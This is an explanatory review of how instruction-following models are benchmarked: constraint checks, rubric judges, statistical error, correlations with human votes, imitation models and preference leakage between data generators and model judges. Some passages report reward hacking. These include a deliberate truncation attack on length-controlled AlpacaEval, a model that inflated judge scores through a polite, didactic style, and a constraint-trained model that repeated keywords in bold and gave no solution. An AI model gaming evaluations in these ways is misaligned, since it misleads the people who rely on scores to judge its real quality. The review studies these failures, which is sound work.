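*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which checks responses with short programs instead of judges. It covers 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a set number of bullet points or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more of these constraints.

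A strict check can reject a response for a trivial reason. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting symbols prevent a match. The loose version of the check therefore tries eight variants of the response, with and without its first line, its last line and its bold or italic marks, and accepts the response if any variant passes. This can wrongly accept a response, for example when deleting the first line brings an overlong response under the word limit.

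For both versions, Zhou and colleagues report the share of individual constraints that a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. Under the strict check, GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints in 2023 but met all of them on only 76.9% of prompts. The share of prompts falls quickly as constraints are added. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, independently, it meets all three only 73% of the time.

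The program doesn't check anything else in the request. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requires a name, location and year, and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. IFEval checks only the word limit, so a response with the wrong name and no year would pass. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a somewhat stricter variant that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, repetitive or in the wrong language, but this variant doesn't check facts either.

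IFEval can also rank training datasets differently from other tests. In experiments in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a smaller, better subset of examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval results. The paper suggests that following constraints depends more on covering enough examples than on the quality of each one.

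### From familiar constraints to new ones

Because IFEval's constraint types are public, developers can generate training data to match them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of Nemotron-4 added these constraint types to synthetic instructions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, including one that requires two statements for every question and another that requires every *N*th word to be in French.

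The table covers an 8-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 3, an open model, at successive stages of training. The model in the last row is the one in the second row after reinforcement learning on prompts with constraints, in which a program rewards the model for meeting them. That training used all 25 of IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which is in IFBench.

| Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
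|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then training on preferences | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Released model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Preference-trained model after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The released model scored 53.5 points lower on the unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues see this as overfitting, with models learning IFEval's particular constraints instead of the general skill. But many of IFBench's constraints are also harder, so the scores alone don't show how much of the difference is due to overfitting.

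In one experiment, models were trained on the 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores changed much less. In another experiment, the training and test constraints were of the same type but had different numbers. For example, the training prompts set a limit of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts a limit of 1 to 20. Models trained this way scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range.

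The IFBench score rose by 19 points, too much to be chance, so constraint training did carry over to some extent. But the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 12 points. The model sometimes met the constraints and neglected the request. One prompt asked for the price that would maximise a flower shop's profit, and also required several keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold many times and gave no solution.

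When the researchers also rewarded responses that a reward model scored highly, the AlpacaEval score recovered most of its loss, reaching 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30. A developer would have preferred the first model based on IFEval alone but the second based on AlpacaEval alone.

IFBench is also limited to what a short program can check. *LIFT* (2026) points out that the benchmark's constraints apply to the whole response and don't test content. IFBench can't test whether a response uses formal language only in the second paragraph, or whether it mentions a particular side effect of a drug.

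### Judges with a list of criteria

A rubric covers such requests by dividing them into yes-or-no questions for a judge to answer. InFoBench, an early benchmark of this kind, splits 500 instructions into 2,250 requirements.

More recent rubrics cover whole conversations. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 1,645 prompts, each with up to 20 criteria. Experts wrote the prompts and kept only those on which a model's response had failed. Some prompts depend on earlier turns, and others depend on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each criterion separately, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-turn prompts, 73.9% of those that depend on earlier turns and 72.8% of those that depend on a system prompt.

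The all-or-nothing rule magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. A perfect response to a prompt with eight criteria would then pass only 0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 66% of the time. If the judge were right 99% of the time, the response would pass 92% of the time.

Judges often score well below 95% on difficult criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether a response meets one criterion. Four models initially disagreed on every case. In the 1,452 hardest, the disagreement remained after a second look, and two further models settled the answer.

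GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 56% on these hard cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses meet and its accuracy on criteria they don't, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.1 reached 72% and o3 reached 85%.

The figure for o3 is probably too high, because o3 was one of the two models that settled the reference answers. Those answers are also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with them in 85% of a sample of 160 cases, so even a perfect judge might score well below 100%. GPT-4o reached 84% on the easier cases, and real rubrics also contain many criteria too clear to have caused any disagreement, so the 56% doesn't describe its accuracy in an ordinary benchmark run.

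### One response, three scores

The rules can give completely different results for a simple response. Suppose the prompt is "How many vowels are in the word hello? Do not use any commas.", the reference answer is "The word hello has two vowels", and a model responds "The word hello has three vowels".

| Rule | What happens | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference | Five of six words match: 2 × 5/(6 + 6) | 83 |
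| Constraint check | The program finds no commas | 100 |
| Rubric: right number, no commas | The response fails the first criterion | 0 |

The overlap score is high because the one word that matters gets no more weight than "the". The program checks the punctuation but not whether the number is correct. Only the rubric includes correctness, and its score is right only if the judge counts the vowels correctly.

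If the model had instead given the right answer, "Two", it would have scored 29 for overlap and 100 under both other rules. The wrong answer therefore scores far higher than the right one on overlap, the same on the constraint check, and lower on the rubric.

### How small a difference a benchmark can detect

Benchmark scores have sampling error, just as audits do. For a win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is

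$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{805}}=0.0176
$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 46.5% to 53.5%. This is an upper estimate, because the judge gives probabilities, which vary less from prompt to prompt than outright wins and losses do.

The difference between two models' scores is affected by the uncertainty in both. Because the models answer the same prompts and tend to struggle with the same ones, their results are correlated, which makes the difference less uncertain. If the correlation is 0.5 and each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, a gap of about 3.5 points is clearly more than chance. If the results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points, and the gap would have to be about 5 points.

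A one-point difference on AlpacaEval means very little, because researchers would need about 19,000 prompts to detect one reliably, assuming the results are independent. But the drop from 31% to under 15% when a weaker generator wrote the PiKa data is far too large to be chance.

| Test | Prompts | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct's everyday instructions | 252 | 3.1 points | ± 6.2 |
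| IFBench | 300 | 2.9 points | ± 5.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.1 points | ± 4.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | 1.2 points | ± 2.4 |

These intervals cover only the luck of the prompt sample, not a judge's biases.

### Which tests still separate the best models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, or so near the maximum, that the differences are no longer informative. MT-Bench was saturated by April 2024. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Only 43 of the 190 pairs met this test on MT-Bench, compared with 158 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 166 on Arena-Hard.

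IFEval scores also became too high to separate the best models. By mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, according to Pyatkin and colleagues, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 92.2% after constraint training. At a score of 90%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the difference between 91% and 93% could easily be due to chance. A low IFEval score can still reveal a problem in a small or newly tuned model, but the test is no longer suitable for ranking the best models.

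AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each compare models with a fixed opponent from 2023. The best models of late 2026 probably beat these opponents on nearly every prompt, so their win rates would bunch up near 100%. A newer opponent would spread the scores out again, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

IFBench and AdvancedIF left more room for improvement when they appeared. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. In November 2025, He and colleagues reported average AdvancedIF scores of 77.9% for GPT-5 and 74.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. That 3.2-point gap is only about twice its standard error, if the results are independent. On conversations that depend on earlier turns, the two models scored almost the same (73.9% and 73.3%).

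The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any of these and probably score higher, so the 2025 results can't show how the current leaders rank or whether these two benchmarks still distinguish between them.

### What all the rules leave out

None of these benchmarks tests a model over weeks of use. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have one exchange per prompt, MT-Bench has two, and AdvancedIF's longest category averages about 11 turns. Averaging over one attempt per prompt also hides occasional failures, which matter more as people use a model more often. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and models remained unreliable in emergencies, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

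The scores also apply only to prompts like those in the test. AlpacaEval consists of fairly simple requests in English, and Li, Chiang and colleagues removed other languages and longer conversations from Arena-Hard. A standard error of 1.8 points describes how the score might change with another 805 prompts of the same kind. It doesn't cover changes in the kind of prompt, which can have a much larger effect. TÜLU 3's score fell from 82.4 to 28.9 after such a change.

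Finally, these benchmarks reward models for doing what a prompt asks, but some requests should be refused. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026) classifies AlpacaEval's prompts as harmless and uses separate datasets to measure how often models comply with harmful requests. AdvancedIF includes safety rules in some system prompts but tests them as further instructions to follow.

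Suppose someone asks for instructions, in under 100 words, for poisoning a neighbour's dog. A working recipe within the limit and a short refusal would both pass IFEval's word-limit check. A rubric that listed only what the user wanted would pass the recipe and fail the refusal.

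## What agreement between benchmarks and human raters shows

Designers of judge-scored benchmarks usually defend them by showing that they rank models much as people do. They often report correlations above 0.9. A correlation that high is good evidence that a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It is much weaker evidence that the benchmark correctly ranks two models of similar quality, and it doesn't show that people preferred the more accurate responses.

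### Single verdicts and whole rankings

Agreement on single verdicts is the share of comparisons in which a judge and a person pick the same response, while agreement on rankings is how closely the order of models by judge score matches their order by human votes. A judge can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's on a share *p* of prompts, and a judge makes the same choice as people with probability *a*, whichever model they prefer. The judge's win rate for A is then

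$$
q = ap+(1-a)(1-p)=\tfrac12+(2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)
$$

If *a* is 0.7 and people prefer A on 60% of prompts, A's win rate according to the judge is 54%. The judge still ranks A first even though it disagrees with people on 30% of prompts, provided there are enough prompts to distinguish 54% from 50%.

Now suppose another judge matches people on 90% of prompts, but all its mistakes favour B, perhaps because B writes longer responses. If people prefer A on 55% of prompts, this judge gives A a win rate of only 45% and wrongly ranks B above A. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel out mistakes that affect all models equally, but not mistakes that favour one kind of model.

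### A rank correlation on six models

Here are invented results for six models. The human score is the share of votes each model won against a common opponent.

| Model | Human score | Benchmark score | Human rank | Benchmark rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 55 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 61 | 57 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 48 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 35 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
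| F | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the differences *d* between the two ranks. For all six models, and then for the closest three, it is

$$
\rho_{\text{all}}=1-\frac{6\times 8}{6\,(6^2-1)}=0.77,\qquad
\rho_{A,B,C}=1-\frac{6\times 8}{3\,(3^2-1)}=-1
$$

The benchmark ranks the three best models in the reverse of the human order, but the overall correlation is still fairly high because the other three are easy to place. Adding more models hides the problem further. With 20 models and the same reversal at the top, the correlation would be 0.994.

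The measured agreement also depends on the choice of coefficient. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.996 for these six models. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, or 12/15 − 3/15 = 0.60. A benchmark designer could truthfully report any of the three figures.

For a developer, choosing between two training datasets is usually like ranking A, B and C, because two models tuned from the same base with the same recipe often perform similarly. The human ranking of such models may also be uncertain. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, pointed out that Spearman's correlation ignores this uncertainty and treats a one-point lead the same as a forty-point lead if the ranks are the same.

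### The figures that benchmark designers report

Li, Chiang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, counting only votes on Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts. The correlation was 93.2% with votes on all English prompts, and it ranged from 70.5% to 95.2% when other judges replaced the usual one.

Dubois and colleagues found that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a *p*-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Li, Chiang and colleagues obtained 91.9% for the same length-controlled benchmark in their own comparison.

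A stricter measure of agreement gives credit only when both rankings separate two models with confidence and in the same order. By that measure, MT-Bench's agreement with Chatbot Arena was only about a quarter. Yet Auto Arena, a project that ranks models through head-to-head contests, lists a Spearman correlation of 89.3% between the two.

Auto Arena reports a 90.1% correlation between human votes and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This is about as high as the correlation for MT-Bench, even though MMLU doesn't require a model to write a helpful response. Strong models tend to be strong at most things, so almost any sensible test will rank a wide range of models in a similar order. A high correlation with human votes is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark measures what people vote on.

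Comparisons of the same pair of benchmarks can also give very different correlations. *LiveBench* (2024), which introduced a test made of questions with definite answers, reports correlations of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared eight leading models and found correlations of only 0.65 and 0.51. They took these as a sign that preference benchmarks don't track established tests. But with eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.89, so the two sets of results don't clearly conflict.

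### What BenchBench found

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined this problem across more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and released a software package called BenchBench for measuring agreement. Three choices had large effects on the results:

- **The reference benchmark.** AlpacaEval 2 had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although researchers often treat those two as measures of the same thing.
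- **The models.** The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. It was lower on average for models next to each other in the ranking than for models drawn at random, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.
- **The coefficient.** Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same data. Researchers have nevertheless applied the same threshold for "high" agreement to both kinds.

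Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several reference benchmarks, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and comparing a benchmark's correlation with those of other benchmarks instead of with a fixed threshold. Together these steps reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

More consistent figures may still not help a developer who only needs to compare two similar models, because random sampling from the whole range of models favours high correlations. Perlitz and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting separate figures for small groups of neighbouring models. Low agreement within such a group may mean that the benchmarks measure different things, or merely that neither has enough prompts to separate the models.

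### From agreement to quality

When a benchmark has a high correlation with human votes, developers often treat a good score for a new model as evidence that the model is good. That inference rests on three premises:

1. The judge's scores matched people's preferences on past models.
2. The new model resembles those models in whatever made the scores match.
3. People's preferences track quality.

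The published correlations support the first premise for wide ranges of models, but only for the judge and instructions tested. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. More detailed instructions reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge shifted it by up to 56.1 points, though overall accuracy seldom changed much. A judge that becomes stricter toward all models may still rank them correctly, but its new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

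Even the same judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when judges repeated a comparison at a setting that makes their output more random, their verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average. At that rate, about 14 outcomes on a 100-question benchmark would differ between two runs. If changes in both directions are equally likely, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by about √13.6 = 3.7 points. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the same rate would typically move the score by about 1.3 points. Although that is small compared with the difference between a weak and a strong model, it could obscure the difference between two good datasets.

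### Models unlike those in the validation set

The second premise is most likely to fail when developers optimise for the benchmark. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking length-controlled AlpacaEval. They cut almost all of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long.

The regression then attributed the responses' poor quality to their short length and predicted that the model would do well at normal length. The win rate rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. The researchers added a penalty that limits how much the regression can attribute to length, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. The 0.98 correlation would not have revealed this problem, because ordinary models don't truncate their responses in this way.

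Ordinary training can have a similar effect without intent to cheat. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that ranked above a version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. Its developers had tuned it on Magpie data and then applied DPO, a method of training on preferences. The model wrote long, didactic and blandly polite responses to every prompt, which the researchers call "stylistic reward hacking". A correlation calculated before such models existed can't show how a judge will score them.

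### The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs

The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained base models to imitate ChatGPT, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT's responses from conversations users had shared online, from a research dataset and from chat servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

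About 70 crowd workers compared the tuned models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each response. They rated about 70% of the tuned models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Their ratings rose with the size of the base model but soon levelled off as imitation data increased. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

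On tests with definite answers, however, scores for general knowledge (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and programming (HumanEval) stayed about the same or fell as the researchers added broad imitation data.

Imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task worked much better. The researchers took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar examples. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31.

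| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation of similar questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the task-specific data closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that a model improves on tasks its training data cover well, while a modest amount of mixed conversation adds little to the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

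The broad data did teach style. When ChatGPT's response contained a list, untuned LLaMA's response also contained one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most imitation data and 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong.

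Some of this style was useful. The tuned models produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does.

The contrast between ratings and test scores is somewhat less clear than it looks. Ties count towards the 70%, so a model identical to ChatGPT would also get 70% if raters called 40% of comparisons a tie. The researchers also left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers can't review them reliably, so the ratings and HumanEval cover different abilities.

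The drop on Natural Questions may not mean that the models lost knowledge, either. The benchmark expects short answers, and the researchers suspect that training on chatty responses conflicts with that format. Task-specific data may also have helped partly by teaching the right format. But format doesn't explain why some confident, well-organised responses are false, and raters without expertise or much time can easily miss the errors.

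### Style and substance in judges' verdicts

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same problem in model judges. They modified Arena-Hard so that the judge rated each response on five criteria and gave an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score across the models they tested was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

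These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, since a judge that likes a response may give it high marks for everything. A second experiment is more informative. The researchers altered the responses of their best-scoring model in four ways and measured how much its score fell:

| Change to every response | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
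| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The changes weren't equally large, because a sarcastic tone affects a whole response while a false statement may occupy one sentence. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, chosen to save money, and no people rated the altered responses. The experiment shows that a model could give a false answer to every prompt and keep most of its score, but not whether human raters would have penalised the errors more.

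The researchers also compared judge scores with 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety. Applying DPO to the Magpie-tuned model had these effects:

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 18.0 | 40.8 |
| World knowledge | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 21.8 ± 0.5 |
| Instruction-following | 36.6 ± 3.4 | 38.5 ± 3.4 |
| Safety | 43.9 ± 0.3 | 48.9 ± 0.3 |

The judge's score more than doubled, while knowledge declined and instruction-following barely changed. But safety improved, so the judge's preference had some connection to substance. DPO on two other datasets also raised judge scores and lowered knowledge, but it improved safety by less than a point.

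A follow-up, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined individual verdicts on Arena-Hard instead of models' average scores. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a judge's overall verdict *o* from its ratings *f* on the five criteria:

$$
o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i
$$

Another version of the analysis also included squares and products of the ratings. If a judge weighs the criteria consistently, its ratings on them should explain most of the variation in its verdicts. The ratings left 26% of that variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without step-by-step reasoning. Ratings on most pairs of criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, which suggests that the judges hardly distinguished between the criteria.

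Converting the verdicts into a ranking with Arena-Hard's usual Bradley–Terry method averaged out most of the scatter, and the criteria explained almost all the variation that remained. This averaging may also be why style correlated almost perfectly with the overall score in the 2024 study, which compared whole models.

The unexplained part may reflect valid considerations outside the five criteria rather than noise. The four judges were also weaker than the best current models. Even so, a stable ranking doesn't show that a judge applied its stated criteria.

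### What later distillation changed

The imitation study concluded that copying a stronger model's responses is a poor way to catch up with it, but later results count against this as a general claim. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from its R1 model. DeepSeek reported that a 7-billion-parameter version solved 55.5% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

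Distillation can therefore pass on real problem-solving ability. DeepSeek's models started from stronger base models than the imitation models did, and they trained on the steps of a solution instead of a short chat response. Their training data also concentrated on subjects such as mathematics and code.

Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for such a result. They found that imitation works when the data closely match the task, and they expected better base models or much more data to narrow the gap. The later success mainly refutes their broadly pessimistic title.

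Crowd workers and GPT-4 both gave high ratings to models whose knowledge had not improved. Those ratings would be just as misleading if every later attempt at distillation had succeeded. The evidence for DeepSeek's success with distillation came from problems with known answers. A preference score alone could not have shown whether a model had learned to solve such problems or only to write convincing solutions.

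### Construct validity

Researchers who design psychological tests call this problem construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applied the idea to language models in a review of 445 articles from leading conferences. It warns that when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the quality of interest, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. It also provides a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

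*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) considers several kinds of validity for model judges. Three of them help explain what an agreement figure can support:

- **Face validity** means that a measurement looks reasonable. Judges do well here because they explain their verdicts fluently, even when the verdicts are wrong.
- **Convergent validity** means that a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same quality. A correlation with Chatbot Arena is evidence of this kind.
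- **Discriminant validity** means that a measurement doesn't simply follow measurements of other qualities. A judge lacks it if its ratings for correctness rise whenever a response is better written.

Benchmark designers mostly report convergent validity. To test discriminant validity, they could change one quality at a time, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues did by inserting errors, and check whether the score for that quality changes.

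Two benchmarks can also agree because they use the same method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that whether two benchmarks both used a model judge predicted the similarity of their results better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. The finding held when the researchers replaced their default judge with another model. If a new dataset raises a model's scores on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use model judges, the second result is only partly independent confirmation of the first. An improvement on a test with known answers would add more evidence, even if that test correlates less closely with human votes.

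## When the training data, the test and the judge share a source

A judge's score is weaker evidence of a dataset's quality if a model related to the judge wrote the data, if the data includes test items, or if developers chose the data because it scored well. In each case, the score can rise even if the tuned model hasn't improved.

### Why independent errors matter

Two measurements support each other only to the extent that their errors are independent. If a check passes 80% of good datasets and 20% of bad ones, a good dataset is four times as likely to pass as a bad one. With two such independent checks, it is 16 times as likely to pass both. If the second check always makes the same mistakes as the first, the ratio stays at four.

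Judges from different companies share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth this many independent judges:

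$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18
$$

At this correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimates that hard items explain only about 7% of this shortfall. A separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, also gave an effective number of 2.0.

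### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the judge is related to the generator. Preference leakage means that a related judge *J* gives the tuned model's responses *y* a higher score *S* on average than an unrelated judge *J*′ that is equally good at assessing quality:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[S_J(y)\right]>\mathbb{E}\left[S_{J'}(y)\right]
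$$

The suspected cause is that the tuned model picks up the generator's style, format and wording from the training data, and a related judge favours them. The generator and judge can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so probably share much of their design and pretraining data.

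For the main experiment, Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each responded to every prompt. The researchers tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of responses. They then compared the tuned models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, using the three models that had written the responses as judges.

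These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for two versions of Mistral:

| Judge | Wins for Mistral tuned on GPT-4o's responses | Wins for Mistral tuned on Gemini's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers the model trained on its own responses. To calculate the preference leakage score, take each tuned model's win rate from its own generator, subtract its average win rate from the two judges, and divide by that average. The score is the mean of the two results:

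$$
\text{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right)=18.4\%
$$

When there are no ties and the two models are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the judges' win rates in percentage points, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3. Changing the judge also changed which model won.

The score doesn't show which judge is wrong, so Li and colleagues had three people compare responses to 100 of the questions. Relative to their votes, Gemini favoured its own tuned models the most, and LLaMA-3.3 favoured its own the least.

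The next table gives the average scores on the two benchmarks, including later tests with Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude-3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
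| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude-3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero, as for GPT-4o with LLaMA-3.3, means the two judges rated the tuned models about equally. There may have been no leakage, or both judges may have favored the same style. In the second case, a model trained on human writing could lose unfairly under either judge, and the score would not show it.

The researchers varied the relationship between generator and judge using Mistral-7B and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

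| Relationship | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the tuned Mistral models wrote the data for a second generation of Mistral models, and the original judges still favoured the models whose training data traced back to them. In the same-series test, the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro.

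When Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4o as the generator of the PiKa data, the tuned model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by more than half. Leakage could explain part of that drop, because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is related to GPT-4o. The same-series score of 7.6% on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that leakage doesn't explain all of it.

Leakage grew with the share of the generator's responses in the training mixture, and the researchers found no safe threshold. Leakage was much lower (5.2%) when the generators only chose between pairs of responses for preference training. The individual figures are rough, since rewording the judges' prompt changed the main Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

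### What the judges respond to

The judges don't seem able to recognize responses from models trained on their data. When Li and colleagues asked them to, they were right 41% to 53% of the time for single responses and 30% to 52% for pairs, no better than guessing. But a small text classifier correctly identified which of three tuned models had written a response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the responses do carry traces of the generator.

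The researchers had another model rewrite the responses, keeping their meaning, to find out which traces matter. For the GPT and Gemini pair, neutralising the style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8%. For LLaMA and Gemini, neutralising either cut the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style and format account for a good part of the effect, though rewriting may also have removed differences that a reader would value.

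Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. One sentence in the paper has leakage as greater on objective questions, but this contradicts the paper's results and is presumably a slip.

Public leaderboards provide only weak evidence. Li and colleagues compared models' rankings on AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena. Three sizes of Vicuna, a model trained on output from OpenAI's models, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. A shift of one or two places could have many causes, since 41 models were on both lists and only three were Vicunas.

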